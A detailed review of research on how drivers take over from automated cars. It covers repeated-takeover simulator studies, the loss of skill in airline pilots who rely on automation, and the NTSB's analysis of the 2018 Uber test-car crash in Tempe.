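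Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments from aviation, process control and other supervisory work to examine the effects of the degree of automation, or how much of a task the machine does. A machine might only gather information, or it might also recommend an action or carry it out. In a pattern called the lumberjack effect, more automation improved routine performance, but people became less aware of the situation and had more trouble recovering when the automation failed or something unexpected happened.

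Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) questioned whether the trade-off in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails applies outside simple laboratory tasks. They looked for it among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test of the effect. Even if Jamieson and Skraaning are right, professional operators have training that ordinary drivers lack, so the results would offer limited reassurance about cars.

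A further difficulty in applying Onnasch's analysis to drivers is that it concerns the degree of automation, which can change independently of reliability, or how often the automation does its job correctly. Ordinary cruise control does one small part of the driving and hardly ever fails at it. A car that steers, brakes and changes lanes does much more, but may need help every few miles. The analysis covers the move from cruise control to such a car, while the argument about rare handoffs concerns what happens when that car starts to need help only once in thousands of miles.

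Greenlee's comparison of automated and manual driving is also about the degree of automation, as is the Macquarie study. The Volvo team tested only automation that was almost perfect, and the Leeds team tested only automation that failed in every trial. Comparing their results cannot show the effect of reliability, because the failures, tasks and measures also differed. The direct evidence that people monitor more reliable automation less well still comes mainly from simulated cockpits.

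Adding functions and making handoffs rarer also have different effects on takeover failures per mile. The hypothetical car A had 20 failures per million miles. If its maker added automatic lane changes, and drivers became twice as likely to fail at each handoff while the handoff rate stayed the same, the car would have 40. If the maker instead made handoffs ten times rarer without adding functions, drivers would have to become ten times as likely to fail for the rate to return to 20.

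## Simulator and test-track studies of first and repeated takeovers

When unplanned handoffs are years apart, safety depends on how well a driver handles the first one without practice (first-exposure performance). Researchers can estimate how much practice helps by having the same people take over more than once and comparing their attempts.

### How much the second takeover improves

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. On average, drivers took over 1.00 second faster the second time than the first, a large gain compared with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The second takeover came in the same drive or in a repeat of the same scenario, so drivers probably still remembered the first one well.

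Part of the gain may come from expectation rather than skill, since drivers who have had one request during an experiment have good reason to expect another. Drivers took over about half a second faster when they could anticipate a request, for example because requests came at regular intervals, but at most five studies tested this.

The benefit of practice could be larger than one second, because the averages leave out drivers who never responded, and failures to respond may be more common at the first request. Zhang and colleagues also found that individual takeover times varied more when the average was longer, so a group of unpractised drivers probably includes more people who are dangerously slow.

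The quality of control needs to be measured separately from the speed of the takeover. *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (Gold, Happee and Bengler, 2017) modelled both using 753 takeovers in driving simulators, and checked the model against 729 takeovers from five other experiments. The strongest influences were the time budget, the density of traffic and how many takeovers the driver had already done. The driver's age, the lane and the driver's activity before the request mattered much less.

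Gold (2016), in *Modeling of Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicle Guidance*, an earlier doctoral thesis on the same 753 takeovers, gives the equations. One of them predicts the smallest time to collision during the takeover, where time to collision is how long the car would take to hit something if it kept its speed and course. A crash counts as zero. If B is the time budget in seconds and n is the takeover's place in the sequence (1 for the first), the equation is:

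smallest time to collision = 0.55 × B + 0.41 × ln(n) + terms for traffic, lane, age and the driver's other task

Drivers' time to spare increases with the logarithm of the number of takeovers, so each doubling brings the same gain. They have 0.29 seconds more at the second takeover than at the first, and 0.57 seconds more by the fourth, about as much as an extra second of time budget would give them. Drivers therefore improve most over the first few takeovers.

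This table compares practice with the other two main influences. The last column uses Gold's equation.

| Change | Takeover time (Zhang and colleagues) | Smallest time to collision (Gold) |
|---|---|---|
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 s shorter | 0.29 s more |
| Longer time budget | 1.35 s longer | 0.55 s more per extra second |
| Traffic instead of an empty road | 0.49 s longer | 1.2 s less at 15 vehicles per km |

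With a longer time budget, drivers respond later but keep a larger safety margin, because they can look around before acting. With practice, they respond sooner and keep a larger margin. In Gold's experiments, practice also made drivers brake and steer less sharply.

Gold warned that practice may save less time than the model estimates. Drivers' other tasks were not spread evenly across first and later takeovers, so some of the effect attributed to practice may come from those tasks. The equation's typical error for a single takeover is about 1.1 seconds, so practice improves average performance but may not improve a particular driver's.

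More seriously, all the experiments behind the model used the same scenario, in which two crashed vehicles blocked the lane. By the third request, a driver could guess what was ahead. An owner can't do this when handoffs are years apart and have different causes, such as roadworks one time and a failed sensor the next.

### Five days of commuting in a simulator

In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour*, Large, Burnett and colleagues asked 49 drivers, mostly staff and postgraduate students at the University of Nottingham, to make the same 30-minute simulated commute on five consecutive weekdays. They drove by hand for about five minutes, let the car drive for about 20 minutes on a dual carriageway, and drove the last five minutes into the city themselves.

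The car was at Level 3, and participants could do whatever they liked while it drove. More than 80% used their phones, some read or worked on laptops, and a few slept.

On four of the days, the only handoff was a planned one at the end of the dual carriageway. The car gave drivers a 60-second warning to prepare, then issued a takeover request ten seconds before the handoff. On day four, bad weather caused an emergency handoff, with an urgent alarm and the ten-second request but no 60-second warning. The table shows the car's average position in the ten seconds after drivers took over.

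| Day | Handoff | Position of the car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planned | Drifted more than 2 metres to the left and was still out of its lane after ten seconds |
| 2 and 3 | Planned | Drifted out of its lane and took about eight seconds to return |
| 4 | Emergency | Stayed in its lane, with the smallest drift of the week |
| 5 | Planned | Stayed in its lane |

The car also wavered less within the ten seconds as the week went on. But drivers watched the road less, for about a third of the automated period on day one and less than a fifth on day five. Their average trust in the car was already 5.4 out of 7 on day one and generally rose, with no drop after the emergency.

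The RAC Foundation's *Drivers and conditionally-autonomous cars* (2019), a summary by the charity that funded the study, adds that drivers became more complacent about the planned handoffs. They increasingly used the 60 seconds' notice to put their things away without hurrying instead of preparing to drive.

The result on day four is encouraging but hard to interpret. The emergency was the drivers' first unplanned handoff in the study, but they had already practised three planned ones. No comparison group faced the emergency on day one, so it is unclear how much the planned handoffs helped. Large and colleagues suspect that the alarm made drivers more alert. The emergency was also easy to handle once drivers had taken over, because there was little traffic and they did not need to change lanes.

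Some of the improvement over the week may have come from getting used to the simulator. Participants steered it by hand for about ten minutes a day, and the study had no comparison group that drove by hand all week. Their continued trust after the emergency is reasonable, since the car gave them the promised notice. A failure without warning might have affected their trust differently.

### Operating the controls and judging the situation

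Practice can teach drivers to find the pedals and steer smoothly after 20 minutes of looking at a phone. It can also teach them to judge the situation, for example by checking whether the next lane is free. The Nottingham study suggests that drivers can learn to operate the controls without learning to judge the situation.

Half of the Nottingham drivers had a display that told them to check for hazards before resuming control, while the others were told only to resume control. In the emergency, 36% of the first group checked their side mirrors. In the second group, fewer than 4% checked the left mirror and nobody checked the right one, even though these drivers had already taken over three times that week. The extra checks did not noticeably improve steering immediately after the takeover, which is unsurprising because the drivers only had to stay in their lane. In denser traffic, the same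 checks might have prevented a collision.

Another display showed some drivers the condition of the car's sensors throughout the automated period. These drivers looked at the road and put a hand on the wheel 2.1 seconds sooner than the others, but they didn't check their mirrors more often.

Louw and Merat (2017), in *Are you in the loop?*, found signs that drivers can learn where to look. In a simulator at the University of Leeds, 60 people drove for about 20 minutes by hand and another 20 with Level 2 automation. Twice in each drive, the car in front braked hard, leaving about three seconds to avoid a collision. In the automated drive, an alert three seconds earlier warned drivers that the automation was uncertain, and they had to decide for themselves whether to intervene.

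With automation, drivers looked around more widely the second time the car braked. In the three seconds after the brake lights came on, the standard deviation of their horizontal gaze was 4.0 degrees the first time and 6.8 degrees the second. When they drove by hand, their gaze was spread relatively widely both times. Louw and Merat concluded that the drivers had learned to check the neighbouring lane in case they needed to move into it.

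This is evidence that drivers were better prepared, although a wider gaze does not show that they avoided the other car more safely. The second event was identical to the first, so drivers may have learned what to do when this particular car braked, which would be less useful in a different kind of handoff.

### Longer periods without a handoff

Rarer handoffs also mean longer uneventful periods before each one. Very short periods of inattention seem to do little lasting harm. Louw and Merat used simulated fog to hide the road from some drivers for about 90 seconds. Once the fog cleared, those drivers looked around in much the same way as drivers who had seen the road throughout.

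Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, tested longer periods of automation in a real car. Seventeen Volvo employees followed another car around a test track at up to about 70 km/h and played a game on a tablet while the automation was on. A person in the back seat was actually driving during these periods, but the participants believed that person was there for safety.

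After either 4.5 or 14 minutes, the car issued a takeover request. About five to seven seconds later, the car in front moved aside to reveal cones laid out like roadworks. Every participant experienced both durations, and about half started with the shorter one.

All the drivers took over well before the cones, and nobody crashed. They began steering at least as early as in manual driving, but they drove about 3 km/h faster through the cones and steered a little more sharply. The researchers found no credible difference in driving between the longer and shorter periods.

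The takeover itself took longer after 14 minutes, at an average of 3.53 seconds compared with 2.91. Most of the difference came from four drivers who failed to switch off the automation at the first attempt because they did not hold down two steering-wheel buttons for the required 0.6 seconds. Without those four, the average after 14 minutes was 3.12 seconds. A simpler switch might have prevented their difficulty.

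Pipkorn and colleagues compare their results with three earlier studies, in which drivers typically met a broken-down vehicle at more than 100 km/h.

| Study | Periods compared | Effect of the longer period on driving |
|---|---|---|
| Pipkorn and colleagues | 4.5 and 14 minutes | No credible difference |
| First earlier study | About 5 and 20 minutes | No difference |
| Second earlier study | 25 and 50 minutes | Worse |
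| Third earlier study | 10 minutes and 1 hour | Worse |

In the studies that found harm, drivers swerved harder after the longer period, and more of them crashed or lost control. It therefore seems that up to about 20 minutes of automated driving does little harm to takeovers, while 50 minutes or more can make them worse, perhaps because drivers become drowsy. This is a tentative conclusion from four studies, none of which compared five minutes with an hour. Zhang and colleagues could not test the effect in their much larger collection of experiments, because many did not report how long the automation had been on.

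Time spent in automated driving and the frequency of handoffs can vary separately, so even a clear answer about duration would not settle the effect of rare handoffs. A commuter who drives 20 minutes at a time may go years without an unplanned handoff but never spend an hour at a stretch in automated driving. A lorry driver might spend many hours at a stretch using a car-like system that hands over several times a day.

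### Takeovers after a clear request

Pipkorn's doctoral thesis, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (2022), is the strongest evidence here against the idea that automation leaves drivers unable to take over. It covers four experiments on test tracks and public roads. A notable number of drivers crashed into an obstacle after supervising highly reliable assisted driving, as did many drivers in the experiments by Victor's team. Nobody crashed when an automated car issued a takeover request before the same event.

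This suggests that good automation need not make takeovers dangerous if the car can detect its limits and give enough notice. It is not evidence that drivers can safely handle silent failures, in which the car gives no warning.

Pipkorn argues that simulators may have made the problem look worse than it is. They can lack the motion that helps people control a real car, and participants know they cannot be hurt. Researchers also use simulators for emergencies too dangerous to stage on a road. The timing of the request is another possible explanation. In several simulator studies, the request and the hazard appeared together, whereas drivers on the test track had several seconds to get their hands on the wheel before they could see the cones.

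However, the test track may have made takeovers look too easy. The 17 drivers had already driven through the cones twice by hand, so they knew how to respond to them. Speeds were moderate, and the longest automated period was 14 minutes. No one crashed, but with so few drivers, the true crash rate could still be as high as about one in six.

Drivers who take over in time may still not be watching the road. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, filmed 30 Volvo employees on public roads in Gothenburg. A hidden human driver again simulated the automation. The participants could use their phones or read while the car drove. They received four takeover requests in about an hour, each after four to six minutes of automated driving.

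When the request came, 37% of drivers' gaze was on the road. One second later, it was 8%, because drivers had looked down to read the message on the instrument display. The Cadillac drivers whom Gershon and colleagues recorded also looked at their instruments when the automation disengaged. In Gothenburg, drivers' attention to the road took about 15 seconds after the request to return to the level of manual driving.

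A driver who takes over after three seconds would then drive for another 12 seconds while paying less attention to the road than usual. At 80 km/h, the car would travel about 270 metres in that time. The study did not stage a hazard after the handoffs, so it is unclear how often such a driver would miss one.

Repetition did not significantly change where drivers looked. In the six seconds after each of the four requests, they spent a median of 35% to 37% of the time looking at the road. Louw and Merat found otherwise, possibly because their drivers had to deal with a braking car, while the Gothenburg drivers had a message to read and faced no immediate danger. Drivers may therefore get faster at taking over without watching the road more as they do so.

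The Gothenburg drivers had also practised switching the automation on and off several times before the recorded requests, so their first recorded takeover was not a true first exposure. Any early improvement could have happened during practice. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that over a longer period, drivers might learn to recognise the sound and spend less time reading the message. They might also come to trust the car more and look at the road less while it drives.

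### Practice over days and gaps of months

All of these studies tested drivers soon after practice. Even the Nottingham drivers had taken over the day before, so that study shows how people learn over a week but not what they retain after months without a handoff.

Gold's equation has the same limitation. It includes the number of takeovers a driver has done but not how long ago they happened, so it would predict the same benefit from three earlier takeovers whether the driver did them that afternoon or over the previous 20 years. Gold did warn that drivers could lose skill if better systems made takeovers less frequent.

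First-exposure performance gives a rough limit on how much drivers can lose by forgetting earlier takeovers, since a driver who has forgotten all of them should perform about as they did the first time. In Zhang and colleagues' results, that driver would take over about a second later on average. A driver with a ten-second time budget could often still take over in time. In the silent steering failure from Mole and colleagues' model, the driver took over with two seconds left, so a one-second delay would halve the margin.

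A one-second delay can't be converted directly into a probability that a takeover will fail, and Zhang and colleagues caution against using their averages to estimate crashes. But even if losing all practice doubled the probability of failure at each handoff, making handoffs ten times rarer would still reduce takeover failures per mile by 80%.

The loss on the road could be greater than the laboratory figure, because a first takeover in an experiment is easier than one after years of trouble-free driving. Participants have usually just heard how the system works, and many have practised switching it off. They also have reason to expect something to happen before the session ends. A car owner may have forgotten the instructions, stopped expecting takeover requests, and become less skilled at manual driving. To measure the combined effect, researchers would have to let drivers practise, leave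 them for months with automation that never hands over unexpectedly, and then test them once without warning.

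## Evidence on the loss of driving and flying skills

The experiments on repeated takeovers do not show how much drivers forget between unplanned handoffs. The oldest evidence on forgetting comes from aviation, where autopilots have done much of the routine flying for decades.

Deskilling can occur because experienced drivers' skills decay or because new drivers never acquire them. A driver who has lost no skill may still drive differently for a few minutes after the automation switches off, for example by following the car in front too closely.

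To show that skills decay, researchers have to test the same people before and after a period without practice. To show that newcomers fail to learn the skills, they have to compare people who learned with automation to people who learned without it. A short-lived after-effect of using automation should fade during the same trip.

### Four months without practice

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), in *The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills*, trained two groups in an aircraft simulator, giving one group twice as much training as the other, and tested both again after four months without practice. Participants had become worse at procedures, which are fixed sequences of separate steps, by enough to matter operationally. Their control of the aircraft had also declined on some measures, but never by that much.

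One likely reason is that control gives constant feedback. A pilot who drifts off course can see the error and correct it, but a pilot who forgets a step in a procedure may get no warning. Driving with automation requires both kinds of skill. Keeping a car in its lane takes continuous control, while switching off the automation can require a procedure. Four drivers in Pipkorn's test-track study got that procedure wrong at the first attempt.

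Four months is much shorter than the gap between unplanned handoffs in a very reliable car. A review by the American research organisation MITRE (2021) describes an experiment in which 465 students practised a tracking task for either one hour or eight, then returned between one day and two years later. The longer the gap, the less skill they retained, and after two years the students with eight hours of practice did no better than those with one. Even skill at continuous control can therefore fade if people never use it.

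In a related experiment with 538 students, those with more training needed proportionately fewer attempts to regain their former level. Fast relearning is useful to a pilot who can book a simulator session before returning to work, but it does little for a driver who gets only one attempt in an emergency.

### Airline pilots who rely on automation

Airline pilots fly all year, but automation does much of the flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined which manual skills they retain by testing 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 hours of flying experience, including 623 in the past year.

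First, the pilots followed a route already programmed into the aircraft's computer. They flew part of it on autopilot. They also flew by hand, both with a flight director, a display that shows which control inputs to make, and with only the basic instruments. All 16 had trained thoroughly in flying from basic instruments, but only two said they still practised it at least sometimes. Eleven sometimes practised hand-flying with the flight director on.

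The table shows how often the pilots made a significant error during the arrival, the only phase they flew in all three ways. Each pilot had three course, three speed and three altitude assignments.

| Error | Autopilot | By hand with flight director | By hand from basic instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| More than 10 knots off the assigned speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
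| More than 300 feet off the assigned altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |

The differences were not statistically significant, although 16 pilots are too few to rule out a moderate decline in accuracy. The pilots made the most speed errors when they flew by hand with the automatic throttle still on, so some may have misunderstood the throttle rather than lost manual flying skill. Hand control was less reliable when pilots abandoned a landing and climbed away, which is a very busy phase. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments.

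Casner's team then took away the computer that stores the route and shows the aircraft's position on a map. The pilots had to navigate with radio beacons, which all of them had learned to do but none still practised. They remembered how to work the equipment. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the radio correctly, and 15 reached the beacon. But they lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, four failed to set the final approach course, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

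Finally, the researchers made instruments fail without warning, having secretly switched off the system that normally alerts the crew.

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
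| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close enough to a stall to trigger the warning |

These faults resemble silent failures, since no alert identified the problem for the pilots. The pilots noticed something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases, but in 33 cases they strayed from their altitude or heading or came close to a stall. Similarly, a driver could feel that the steering is wrong without working out in time that the automation is following an old lane marking.

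### Mind-wandering and what it may explain

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, about the flight more generally or about something unrelated. During the first test, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 7% when they used only the basic instruments.

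Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed. Mind-wandering was not significantly linked to errors in hand control. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they follow what the automation is doing, but may lose them if they habitually think about something else.

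That would matter for drivers, because a Level 2 driver who supervises closely could stay in practice at judging traffic, unlike a Level 3 driver watching a film. But the correlation has other possible explanations. Wandering thoughts may have caused errors during the test itself, or some pilots may have been both less attentive and less skilled to begin with. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation with navigation errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

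The study had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that flew without automation, so it cannot show how much anyone had declined. Navigation might have declined more than hand-flying simply because the pilots practised it less. Most still did some hand-flying, but none still navigated by beacons alone. The 1971 experiment helps because its participants practised neither control nor procedures for four months, and their procedural skills still declined more. Together, the two studies are good evidence that, without practice, cognitive skills decline more than hand control.

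### Recent practice and hand-flying

Manual control skills also weaken somewhat, and harder tests reveal more weakness. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) asked 66 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 737 simulator towards a runway in cloud with one engine shut down. They had no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle, and had to abandon the landing at the end.

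Examiners rated 78% of the pilots as having the desired level of skill and 22% as tolerable but notably weaker. None of the pilots had failed the licence check they took before the experiment, so even the weaker group was good enough to work. Pilots who had recently done more hand-flying performed better, and recent practice mattered more than experience over a whole career. Recent practice affected how well pilots held the right airspeed, among other skills, and Ebbatson notes that poor airspeed control is a factor in many accidents involving poor manual flying.

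In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach flown with basic instruments. Long-haul crews, who make only a few flights a month, strayed farther from the correct path than short-haul crews. Recent practice again predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

Neither study randomly assigned pilots to different amounts of practice. Pilots who enjoy hand-flying may be better at it and also do more of it, and long-haul pilots may differ from short-haul pilots in other ways. Still, both studies were fairly large and had similar results, and lack of practice is the simplest explanation. If the same is true of drivers, 20 years of driving experience may protect their skills less than they expect.

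Pilots judge their own skill poorly. In Ebbatson's study, 77% believed that flying highly automated aircraft had made their manual skills worse, while examiners rated 22% as weaker. Both figures could be right, since a pilot's skills can decline and still be good. But in a study described in Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 airline pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill, yet flew five basic manoeuvres below the standard for an American airline pilot's licence.

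It is harder to show that lost skill causes accidents. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, identified 73 incidents and accidents between 2010 and 2024 in which airline crews lost control in flight. In 41 of them, the reports cited poor manual flying, late recognition of the aircraft's state or wrong control inputs. This count combines slow understanding with poor handling, and it does not show that the pilots' skills had declined. Leonidov acknowledges that the effect of lost skill on accident rates is difficult to isolate.

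### Following distance after automated driving

The driving experiments instead measured how people drive just after the automation switches off. In a German simulator study from 2014, Skottke and colleagues had 19 people drive manually for 12 km, travel in an automated convoy for 33 km, and then drive manually for another 12 km. In the convoy, the car stayed only 0.3 seconds behind the one in front, or about 8 metres at 100 km/h.

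Drivers kept an average gap of 2.7 seconds before the convoy and 2.1 seconds after it, a drop from 75 metres to about 58 at 100 km/h. A few drivers followed at only half a second after the convoy. The gap returned to roughly its pre-convoy length after about 10 km, or six minutes.

Drivers also wandered more within their lane after the convoy, probably because of time spent in the simulator rather than a loss of steering skill, since a comparison group of 22 people who drove manually throughout showed a similar increase. The comparison group did not start following more closely, which suggests that the convoy caused the shorter gaps. The evidence is weaker because the researchers added the second group later at another university, instead of assigning people to the two groups at random.

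Louw, Goncalves and colleagues tested less extreme automation on simulated city roads in *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?* (2020). They analysed the driving of 28 people, whose cars stayed either 0.5 or 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead while the automation was on. The average gap that drivers kept themselves fell from 3.78 seconds before any automated driving to 2.7 seconds afterwards, or from about 68 metres to 48 at the 40 mph speed limit.

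Automation may not explain all of this fall. Every driver did the manual drive first, while still getting used to the simulator, and nobody drove manually throughout. Louw and colleagues acknowledge that the initial gaps were longer than people usually keep on real roads.

Their comparison of the two automated gaps is more convincing because they varied the order. Drivers shortened their gap by 1.25 seconds after the car had followed closely and by 0.9 seconds after it had kept a longer distance. They seem to have partly copied the car, even though most rated the shorter gap unsafe. It made no significant difference whether they had been free to watch the road or doing a task on a screen. Drivers' accounts of whether they had changed their driving did not match what they had done.

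These results are evidence of a changed habit rather than a lost skill. In the Leeds study, drivers held their chosen gap as steadily after automation as before. The average gaps were not dangerous, since Louw and colleagues give a normal range of 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. The main concern is the minority who follow much more closely, especially in the first seconds after a handoff, when drivers in Pipkorn's Gothenburg study also looked at the road less.

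Other habits may carry over too. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Miller and Boyle in which drivers who had used lane-keeping assistance kept taking long glances away from the road after returning to manual driving.

After-effects like these do not depend on handoffs being rare. A commuter who leaves the motorway twice a day could follow the car ahead too closely after each planned handoff, even if the automation rarely fails. Engineers could reduce the problem by having the automation keep a longer following distance.

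### What drivers say about their own skills

Much of the evidence on how drivers' skills change over months or years comes from drivers' own reports. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios analysed telephone interviews with 60 Australian drivers aged 19 to 78, whose cars had features such as adaptive cruise control, blind-spot warnings and reversing cameras. These are Level 1 and 2 systems or simple warnings, and some of the drivers had hardly used them.

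The drivers mainly reported losing skill at parking. One said, "I can't imagine parking without the rear-view camera". Another said his wife struggled to reverse into a space when a garage lent her a car without a camera. Several said they had more trouble in cars without such aids than they used to.

Some of these problems may come from misplaced expectations rather than lost skill. One driver almost reversed into a pole in her son's car because she had forgotten that it had no parking sensors. Another, used to blind-spot warnings, assumed in a car without them that no warning meant no traffic. Both drivers might have managed well if they had remembered which car they were in. Drivers can make the same mistake in their own cars when a warning system fails silently, because they take the lack of a warning to mean that there is no danger.

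The interviews also suggest that people use automation in riskier conditions. One driver admitted to switching on adaptive cruise control when too tired to drive safely, thinking it would probably react faster. Others reported "zoning out" on long trips or falling asleep. But some changes were for the better, such as keeping a longer gap to the car ahead to avoid setting off the collision warning.

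The claim that assistance systems have weakened drivers' parking skills rests on what drivers said in interviews. Interviews can reveal problems that an experimenter would not think to test, but they cannot show how common or serious those problems are. Drivers may misremember how well they used to park, and the pilots' experience suggests that they may misjudge how well they park now. A single researcher also did the main coding of the interviews.

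The evidence about new drivers is weaker still. One interviewee thought that people should learn to drive without assistance systems so that they know what to do when the systems are absent. This opinion is reasonable and fits a warning from Casner's team that their findings on hand control apply only to pilots who first mastered it. But the interviews did not compare drivers who had learned with and without automation.

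Long use can also help drivers understand an automated system. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite a month-long study by Muslim and Itoh (2021) in which drivers' understanding of a collision-avoidance system and their responses to it improved. They also cite road tests of a prototype Level 3 system by Metz and colleagues (2025), in which drivers' understanding of the system became more accurate with repeated use while their overall trust did not increase. Knowing a system's limits could help a driver take over, even if it does not maintain manual skills.

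### How far the evidence from pilots applies to drivers

The argument that automation will gradually weaken driving skills relies heavily on aviation. For example, a briefing by Britain's Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS, 2023) distinguishes "acute" effects, which arise when a driver resumes control after a period of automation, from "chronic" ones, which build up over repeated use. PACTS suggests that drivers could become worse at controlling the car, scanning the road and responding to hazards. Its examples of both effects are air crashes, and it recommends long-term studies of drivers to find out whether the same happens on the road.

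Some differences suggest that drivers would fare worse than pilots. As Norman pointed out, drivers have less training and less time to respond. Most drivers also never take another test after getting their licence. According to Leonidov, airline pilots in the United States and Europe face proficiency checks at least once a year, although these rarely assess manual flying separately from the use of automation.

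Other differences favour drivers. Driving requires fewer memorised procedures than flying an airliner, and many drivers still drive manually on most trips, whereas the pilots in Casner's study had stopped navigating by beacons altogether. Drivers' ordinary steering skills should therefore hold up well for now, but their ability to work out what has gone wrong with the automation may not. This prediction is based on an analogy with pilots, and none of the driving studies above tested it.

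A direct test would have to follow drivers for months or years. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored such a study of inexperienced private pilots, retesting them 8, 16 and 24 months after they qualified. Amateur pilots are a closer match for ordinary drivers than airline crews are. Researchers could retest new drivers on a similar schedule, with some using automation and others driving only by hand.

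Lost skill would also make manual driving more dangerous. The formula r × p includes only failures when the automation hands over, but a driver who has become worse at judging traffic is a danger on every manual trip. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver has two crashes per million miles when driving manually and one per million with the automation on, including crashes from failed takeovers. If the automation covers half of the driver's miles, the manual crash rate would have to rise from two to three per million to cancel the benefit. If it covers 90%, the manual rate would have to rise to 11. As the automation covers more miles, the driver gets less practice, but would also have to lose more skill before the total number of crashes went up.

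## Crash investigations involving drivers who rarely had to intervene

Crash investigators study takeovers that failed on real roads rather than in staged experiments. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, determines the probable causes of such crashes without assigning legal blame. Its reports contain detailed explanations of why a driver did not act in time. They are weaker evidence on whether the driver had stopped watching because the automation rarely failed, since phones, design faults and poor supervision also played a part.

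### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental automation hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automation did all the driving on routes that Uber had mapped, but the company employed an operator to sit at the wheel, watch the road and take over in an emergency. The table shows the NTSB's reconstruction of the last seconds before the crash, from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

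| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software keeps reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | The software calculates that a collision is imminent but holds back the brakes for one second | Still looking down |
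| About 1 | The brakes are still off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

The alert came too late to help, so this was in effect a silent failure. The operator began to steer about a second after she looked up, which does not suggest that she had lost any driving skill. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time. The average takeover time in experiments, 2.72 seconds, falls within that range. An attentive operator would therefore probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

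The operator had completed this 11.2-mile route 73 times with the automation on, about 800 miles in total, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. She may well have come to expect the car to handle the route without her help. But the number of trips does not show how often she had to intervene, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside marked crosswalks.

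She had also taken over about 19 minutes before the crash, when the car alerted her that the automation was disengaging. She took control three seconds after the alert and switched the automation back on ten seconds later. Evidently, a driver can respond promptly to a takeover request and still miss a failure that comes without warning.

The driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch where the crash happened one lap later. The streaming began before the car reached a public road, so fading attention during a long, uneventful drive cannot explain why she started watching.

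The NTSB called the driver's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and cited research showing that people detect fewer failures in systems that rarely fail. That could explain why she thought it safe to watch a show. However, people also use phones when driving by hand, so her distraction alone does not show that reliable automation caused it. The evidence for that would be stronger if recordings showed that she watched the road closely on her first trips and less closely after many trips in which the car handled the driving.

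### Uber's design and supervision

A better-designed car might have avoided the collision even with the same inattentive operator. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had added the one-second delay in emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not if it could only reduce the force of the impact.

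Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with those systems working and the driver doing nothing. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but it suggests the pedestrian would probably have survived.

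Sheridan and Parasuraman describe a choice between human and machine. Uber relied on the human, but did little to find out how many failures its operators missed.

When this operator began her training, Uber put two people in each car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person, who recorded events on a tablet. Uber said the tablet made the second job simple enough to combine with the first, and that the change allowed it to test more cars. The operator started training to work alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

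The NTSB concluded that removing the second person gave the remaining operator more to do and took away a safeguard. A second person working on a laptop might also have missed the pedestrian, but would probably have noticed the operator watching television.

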